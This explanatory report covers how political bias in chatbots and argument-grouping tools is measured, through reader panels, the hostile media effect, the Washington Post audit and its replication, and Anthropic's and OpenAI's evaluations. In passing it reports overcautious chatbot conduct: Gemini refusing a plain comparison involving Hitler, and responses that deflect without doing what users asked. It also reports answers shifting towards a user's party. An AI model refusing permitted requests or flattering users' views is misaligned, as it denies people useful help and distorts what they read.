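Participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the team asked which answer was more biased, allowed "both" and "neither" as replies, and then asked which way the bias leaned. The extra options matter because a ranking alone, like the one Robinson and colleagues made, couldn't show whether any model was neutral.

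The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score, where negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Participants saw a left slant in its answers on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Participants saw a left slant in its answers on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. Its score is close to zero partly because the left and right slants cancelled out.

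Disagreements between raters can cancel out in the pooled results, as they can in AllSides' averages, so the results by party are more informative. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. In the pooled results, the models from Google and from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, even though Republicans saw a left slant in both.

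In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings covering major models released by late summer 2025. Raters judged every model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five. Grok was rated the most left-slanted, yet Stray and colleagues later found its default answers about equally acceptable to both sides. The change could be due to a newer version of Grok, different questions, or the switch from rating slant to rating approval. Reports of perception scores therefore need to include the date and the exact question raters answered.

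The team also told models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and participants found them less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants judged its answer left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

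A grouping system could apply such an instruction only to text it writes itself, such as headings and key points. It quotes arguments in their original wording, so it could adjust that part of the output only by changing which arguments it shows. The study gives little guidance on how readers would judge that selection.

### The hostile media effect

Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did. This fits the hostile media effect, a pattern psychologists have known about for decades, in which committed people on both sides see the same coverage as biased against them.

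Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. The programmes dealt largely with Israel's responsibility for the deaths.

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 68 | 49 | 27 |
| Average rating (1 = biased against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = biased towards it) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
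| References to Israel they considered favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they considered unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each partisan group thought the programmes favoured the other side. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, so the coverage may have leaned somewhat against Israel. Complaints from both sides don't prove that coverage is balanced.

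Vallone and colleagues propose two reasons why people may find balanced coverage unfair. People who believe that the evidence mostly favours their side will find an even split unfair, even if they agree with everyone else about what a programme contained. People may also notice or remember different content, as the students' estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest. To tell these apart, an evaluator of argument groups could ask raters how many arguments came from each side and compare their answers with the real count. Wrong counts would show that raters misperceived the display. If raters count correctly and still object, they disagree about what mix is fair.

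In both partisan groups, students who thought they knew more about the events saw more bias, so a panel of well-informed partisans may disagree more than a panel of casual readers.

The effect doesn't always appear. When Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, 66 per cent thought the media had been fair, although 89 per cent of those who saw a bias thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed people specific articles about the candidates and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants had strong feelings about either man. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, also reports that the effect is stronger among people with more extreme party affiliations. Raters with mild views could therefore approve a display on abortion that campaigners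 on both sides would reject.

In Westwood and colleagues' study, both Democrats and Republicans saw the chatbots as slanted to the left. The hostile media effect alone would have led Democrats to see a right slant, so their judgment makes it more likely that the answers did lean left. The effect may still explain why Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did.

### How tone and bylines change the verdict

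In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite real political news in four ways, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. About 45 people read each version. Readers perceived more bias in balanced articles when the tone was extreme. The researchers link this to the hostile media effect, because heated wording makes opposing views stand out.

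This evidence is tentative. The groups were small, and according to the paper's abstract an extreme tone worsened readers' reactions, while according to its introduction the changes from tone were minimal. A higher bias rating alone also does not establish the hostile media effect, which requires opposite complaints from the two sides. If the finding holds, a display of passionate arguments could seem less balanced than a display of mild ones with the same political mix.

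Readers' judgments of balance also depend on who they think wrote the text. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two experiments from 2022, with 408 and 789 Americans. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, with three arguments for and three against, but the byline named a journalist, an AI system or both. Readers who saw only the AI's name perceived less hostile bias than those who saw only the journalist's, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The reduction occurred among people with negative or moderate views of AI, but not among those who viewed it positively. The researchers excluded about a fifth of recruits for failing a check on whether they had noticed the author, so the effect on ordinary readers may be smaller.

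The article's text never changed, so the byline alone caused the difference. Labels that mark each argument as left or right are more directly related to balance and could well have a larger effect, but these experiments didn't test them. In the STIC survey, the nine raters saw colours that marked the arguments this way before they read any of them. Westwood and colleagues avoided a similar problem by hiding the models' names, as AllSides does with outlets' names in its blind surveys.

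### What a panel's average can hide

The mix of raters on a panel can determine its result. The 144 students in the Beirut experiment gave an average rating of 3.9, meaning somewhat biased against Israel. If there had been 68 pro-Arab students and 27 pro-Israeli ones, rather than 27 and 68, and each group had kept its average, the overall average would have been 5.0, meaning perfectly fair. An evaluator therefore has to find out and report how many raters came from each side.

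Weighting the three groups equally gives 4.5. This stops the result from depending on how many people from each group signed up, but someone still has to decide which groups to include and whether they deserve equal weight.

Even a carefully chosen panel can produce a misleading average. In this invented example, two panels rate the same gun-control display from −3 (strongly favours the left) to +3 (strongly favours the right). Each panel has four people each from the left, centre and right, and everyone within a group gives the same rating.

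| Invented panel | Left raters | Centre raters | Right raters | Average | Raters who see a tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| B | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 8 of 12 |

Panel A and Panel B both give the display an average tilt score of zero, but everyone on Panel A finds it balanced, while two-thirds of Panel B find it biased against their own side. Publishing each political group's average, along with the share of raters who saw a tilt in each direction, would show this difference.

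An evaluator can't tell from Panel B's ratings whether partisan readers are hostile to a fair display or the system chose weak arguments for both sides. The evaluator could learn more by showing the same people several displays with known mixes of left-wing and right-wing arguments. If left-wing and right-wing raters both move their scores to the right as right-wing arguments are added, they are responding to the mix, even though they disagree about which mix is balanced. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how far the chatbots leaned, but both ranked Elon Musk's xAI second among the companies for left slant.

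Reporting results separately by political leaning requires enough raters in each group. Ratings in the byline experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so 30 raters from each leaning, or 90 in all, would usually put each group's average within half a point of the true figure. With an evenly divided panel of nine, each group would have only three raters and the margin would be more than a point and a half. Raters should also give their scores before talking to one another, since *The Media Bias Taxonomy* notes that discussion among like-minded people can strengthen hostile perceptions.

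Hall concedes that surveys as large as the one in 2025 are too expensive to run regularly. Language models would be cheaper raters, but Grimmer told Fox Business that the models they tested couldn't assess bias as the human participants did. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models' changes to partisan news made readers more receptive to the other side's coverage, but that the models overestimated how well this worked. Hall suggests surveying small groups of users from time to time and training models on their responses, though such models can't replace a panel of readers until they reliably predict readers' verdicts.

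### Should readers have the final say?

The case for relying on readers is strongest on questions of value, such as whether the state should execute murderers. Hall argues that such questions have no objectively unbiased answer to measure against. A grouping system also exists to serve its readers, who won't trust a display that looks lopsided to them just because the developer's count is balanced. Reader panels are also more independent than the method used by Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both graded their chatbots for political bias with their own models.

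In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted. This is evidence against the common worry that readers simply want to hear their own side. But people may also call an answer unslanted because they agree with it, as the fairness ratings in Stray and colleagues' study suggest.

Readers may reward blandness, too. The instruction to be neutral seems to have worked largely by adding ambivalent words, which can make an answer less slanted without making it more useful. In February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had done more harm to society. A grouping system could become similarly bland by dropping each side's most forceful arguments, which might raise its ratings but give readers a poorer account of the debate. Asking raters whether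 the display includes the strongest reason for their own view would help detect this.

Accurate material can also get low ratings for balance. Hall told Harrison that what users see as neutral may be false, and that even a plain statement of facts might seem biased to them. He and his colleagues chose topics that are mainly about values, so their results don't show how readers would judge a factual dispute. A panel drawn equally from both parties might prefer ten arguments on each side about the causes of climate change to a display that follows the scientific evidence. For factual claims like these, an evaluator needs a separate accuracy check that the panel's ratings cannot override.

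## Audits of systems in public use

Few auditors can recruit thousands of readers each time a company updates its chatbot, so many have another AI model grade the answers. The results depend heavily on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers in one 2026 test and in 16 per cent under different conditions. These audits cover chatbots, but anyone auditing a system that groups arguments has to make the same choices about questions, answer length and scoring.

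### Thirty questions, thirty words

In mid-2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to each of six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The questions came from Westwood and colleagues' survey and, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, were designed by researchers. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, at the reading level of an American 14-year-old. The percentages in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* convert to whole answers as follows.

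| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 |

Gemini gave both sides in its other 28 answers. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in five answers and only the right's side in one. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, left out the right's arguments half the time.

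One answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok are only one answer apart, and a second run could easily reverse their order. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large for a second run to reverse. Some of the one-sided answers are also hard to defend by any standard of balance, whether equal space for each side or agreement with public opinion. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which is a question of values. The Decoder notes from Gallup's polls that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades.

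### Why longer answers contain more sides

An independent replication on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced similar results with the Post's instructions. The word limit was then removed, followed by the rest of the instructions.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
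| Replication without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, counting only questions that divide the parties | 15.8% | 0% |

A measure that asks only whether both sides are present will almost always improve as answers get longer. Thirty words have room for perhaps one reason with a little support, and one reason can't represent two sides. Suppose a chatbot picks its arguments at random and picks from the left four times in five. If an answer contains *n* arguments, then:

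chance of only left arguments = 0.8ⁿ

chance of both sides = 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ

| Arguments in the answer | Only left | Only right | Both sides | Left's average share of the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | under 1% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | under 1% | 89% | 80% |

The chatbot in this example never becomes more balanced. Its left-only share falls from 80 to 33 per cent because each extra argument is another chance for a right-wing one to appear. The fall closely resembles GPT-5.5's, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 works this way, because chatbots plan an answer as a whole and the replication didn't count the arguments in each answer.

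The instructions other than the word limit also contributed. For GPT-5.5, dropping them lowered the left-only share by 28 points, compared with 18 points for dropping the word limit. One of them told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication's author suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue a case, as school essays often do, but the differences behind this idea were within the margin of error.

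Few people ask a chatbot for 30 words at a ninth-grade level, so the results without the limit better reflect ordinary use. The short answers are still relevant to software that has to be brief, such as a grouping system, whose headings and key points are usually shorter than 30 words. A model that gives both sides in several paragraphs may drop one when limited to a single line.

### Questions with a side missing

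The last row of the first comparison comes from removing questions instead of instructions. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. An answer that gave only reasons against this counted as left-leaning, though many conservatives would give the same reasons. The replication kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the answer assigned to the left and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the answer assigned to the right.

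The percentages fit five answers to each of 30 questions, 19 of which remained after the cut. If that is right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the cut, and only 15 of them were among the 95 answers to the remaining questions. The other 36 came from the eleven questions cut because few people in one party or the other held the view assigned to that party.

The dispute over whether to drop those questions is about the reference mix. The 30 per cent rule is a version of the minimum level of support that defenders of equal space resort to. Without such a rule, the measure gives credit for false balance. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, saying this could strengthen the American economy, and the argument helped its score. The Decoder makes the related objection that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts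 with scientific consensus or human rights, so asking for both sides means asking the chatbot to treat established facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

The wording of another question also caused trouble. It asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". A conservative who wants elected officials to have some say over public universities could still favour academic freedom, but the question doesn't allow for that position.

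The replication did not rule out that GPT-5.5 leans left. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers to the remaining questions more strictly, checking for any preference between the sides.

| Answers to the 19 surviving questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contain arguments from both sides | 81.1% | 100% |
| Show at least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
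| Fail to give the right's arguments substantive treatment | 21.1% | 0% |

Most of GPT-5.5's answers presented both sides but still favoured one. Graders judged the overall position of 67.4 per cent of its answers to be left of centre, though only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. They judged 81.1 per cent of Claude's answers to be even-handed. The Post's headline figure overstated how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the right in normal use, but these results also showed a lean to the left.

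The graders come from the same two companies as the models they graded, which is a reason for caution, but they did fairly well when checked. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 labels, and a blind human check of 30 answers matched its scores on all 30. The graders disagreed mainly on longer answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas without giving them much credence, which Claude Fable 5 tended to count as "both" and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. A grader has to decide how much of an argument must be present before it counts, which is the same problem as deciding whether a split of eight, one and one is a mix.

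### Asking for each side in turn

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's own test. Evaluators send a chatbot two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compare its responses, rather than counting sides in a single answer. For instance, they ask it to argue for a Democratic health policy and, separately, for the Republican case. The test uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that include essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

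Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each pair of responses. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether the two are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether a response acknowledges opposing views and whether the chatbot refuses the request.

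| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89. Grok and Llama were 30 points apart on that measure but scored almost the same for acknowledging opposing views. A chatbot can respond equally well to both sides while seldom mentioning opposing views to either.

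The comparison between companies is somewhat uneven because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. According to Fortune, Claude's prompt told it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can change the scores appreciably. It also trains Claude for much the same kind of even-handedness that the test measures, so a high score shows that the training worked, but not necessarily that readers would find Claude fair.

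Agreement between graders was weaker than the raw percentages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. But about 90 per cent of pairs passed across the six models, and two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. After a correction for chance, like the one used in Krippendorff's alpha, the two models' 92 per cent becomes about 0.56. If the humans passed a similar share, their 85 per cent becomes about 0.17. Anthropic points out that the models were more consistent than people, but the people may have agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

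The graders also gave the six models similar overall scores, with a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness. However, six models are a small sample for a correlation, and Llama scored 23 points below the next lowest model, so much of the agreement could come from both graders putting Llama last.

When Claude and GPT-5 disagreed about a pair of responses, they often differed on what fairness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked, saying only that the issue was complex and that people differ. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs and Claude failed them. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude's stricter reading is more useful for a display of arguments, because counting labels doesn't show when one side's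 case is weak and the other's is strong.

Newer Claude models have scored about the same or higher. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were helping with a broader review of how the models handle political conversations and free expression. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, against 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. If every pair either passes or fails, failures dropped from about 69 to 23. Most of the gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and for attempts to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100 per cent, the test can do little to distinguish one good model from another.

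### What each method misses

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent on Anthropic's test in April 2026. A few months later, its successor, Opus 4.8, left out arguments from the right in 43 per cent of its answers to the Post. Both results can be correct. A chatbot could answer a neutral question about gun laws with four reasons for stricter laws and one against, but write an equally strong essay for either side on request. It would do well on paired prompts, and it would also pass the Post's test because its answer includes both sides. Only a count of the arguments would reveal the four-to-one mix.

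A chatbot might give two reasons per side when asked a neutral question about guns, but write a forceful essay for gun control and a weak one for gun rights. Auditors would miss this imbalance if they only counted the reasons on each side, but would find it if they used paired prompts that ask for an essay in favor of each.

People who use a grouping system mostly ask the neutral question, in that they choose a topic and read what appears. Counting the arguments in the output therefore matches their use more closely than the paired method does. The paired method could still be useful with collections of articles in place of prompts. An evaluator would build one collection with 60 per cent of its arguments from the right and 40 per cent from the left, then a second with the proportions reversed and articles of similar length and quality. If the left's share fell from 40 per cent to 30 on screen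 when it was the minority, but the right's fell only from 40 to 38, the system would be underrepresenting a left-wing minority more than a right-wing one. A single run on either collection couldn't show this, because many systems lose some minority arguments whichever side they come from.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers wrote about 500 questions, five with different slants on each of 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the government doesn't send in the military.

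GPT-5, as grader, looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more than the other where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI's evaluation of political bias gives each model an overall score from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The earlier models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI's staff wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so it would be more informative to compare a model's score with theirs than with zero.

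Of the faults OpenAI scored, only uneven coverage directly concerns the mix of arguments. It was one of the three most common, along with voicing opinions and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI scored the faults separately as well as together, which matters because a chatbot could improve its overall score by no longer voicing opinions while still giving one side most of the space.

Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. An auditor who used only neutral wording would have missed this. An equivalent test for a grouping system would be to search for "gun grabbers" or "gun nuts" instead of "gun control" and check whether the mix of left, right and centre arguments changes.

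OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses about recipes, code and homework. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, as many as 1 per cent of the political responses could show such signs. The evaluation also left out answers that rely on web search. In these, ChatGPT has to choose among sources, which is the part of its work most like argument grouping.

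### Different users, different countries

Most of these tests send questions from a blank account, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and tailor its answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), researchers at Princeton University had 160 Americans in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts just before the November midterms. Each person asked twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much its answers differ for reasons other than memory.

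Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without information on which answers drew on memory. Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

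The effect is tiny, and the figures are preliminary. A standard audit can't detect it, because if Democrats' answers shift left and Republicans' shift right by the same amount, the average slant stays at zero while each group reads something slightly more agreeable to it. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A check that counted left and right sources would therefore have missed it. A personalised argument display could have the same fault if it put different communities first for different readers.

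*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts about 107 issues from that autumn's election, using 77 kinds of writing task. The team classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, and Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

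That result is very different from the Post's, in which every model but Gemini often left out the American right. The two audits used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of country. But part of the difference may come from using the positions of Swedish parties as reference points. Landing in the middle is also weak evidence of balance, because a model could get there with balanced texts, with moderate opinions, or with as many one-sided texts for a proposal as against it. Only balanced texts would give the reader of a single text both sides.

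Repeating a political quiz over time is a reasonable way to detect drift in a chatbot, but it can't measure how much space the chatbot gives each side, because each quiz answer is a single choice. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with quizzes meant to place people on a partisan scale, and reports that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

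### A neutrality rule without a measure

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that American federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan, but it sets no test or passing score. The results above could therefore be used to argue either for or against GPT-5.5. A company selling it could point out that 81 per cent of its answers to real partisan disputes contained both sides. A critic could reply that 73 per cent of those same two-sided disputes drew an answer with some preference for the left, and that 80 per cent of its short answers gave only the left's side.

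Ceren Budak, who studies political behaviour online at the University of Michigan, wants companies to be clear about the values they build into AI systems, "so that when we are using them we know what we are using" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). For an audit, this means publishing the questions, the length limit, the system prompt and the rule for what counts as a side before anyone runs the test. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test or argue with it.

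### Tools that sort by side

Several public tools sort news or opinions, but none of the audits above covers them. AllSides shows articles from left, centre and right outlets side by side. Ground News, a news aggregator, shows how the outlets covering a story divide among left, centre and right. The Los Angeles Times has a tool for opinion pieces called Insights. Polis, which governments and civic groups use for consultations, has people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike.

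The first two systems count outlets, so an audit has to check more than the displayed numbers, because outlets on the left, right and centre may all be running the same agency report. An auditor could take 100 stories, remove near-identical articles and measure how much the mix of outlets changes. The auditor could then read the remaining articles to see whether those in the right-hand column make the right's case or only report the same facts in a right-leaning outlet.

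The paired method needs almost no changes to work on Insights, because every opinion piece is already a one-sided prompt. An auditor could collect 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing columns on the same topics, then ask readers from both sides to rate the opposing case that the tool writes for each column, without telling them where the text came from. If the tool answers left-wing columns with three sourced arguments and right-wing columns with a vague paragraph, the ratings should show the difference. The two sets of columns would need to be equally extreme, since a fair reply to a fringe claim may look harsher than a fair reply to a moderate one.

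Polis needs a different check because it groups people rather than arguments and does not label the groups left or right. A split over a new cycle lane, for example, may have nothing to do with party politics. To measure political balance, the organisers would have to ask participants for their political leaning and compare the mix in each group with the mix among all participants. They would also have to compare the participants with the public, because people choose whether to join a consultation, and even perfect grouping leaves out those who don't.
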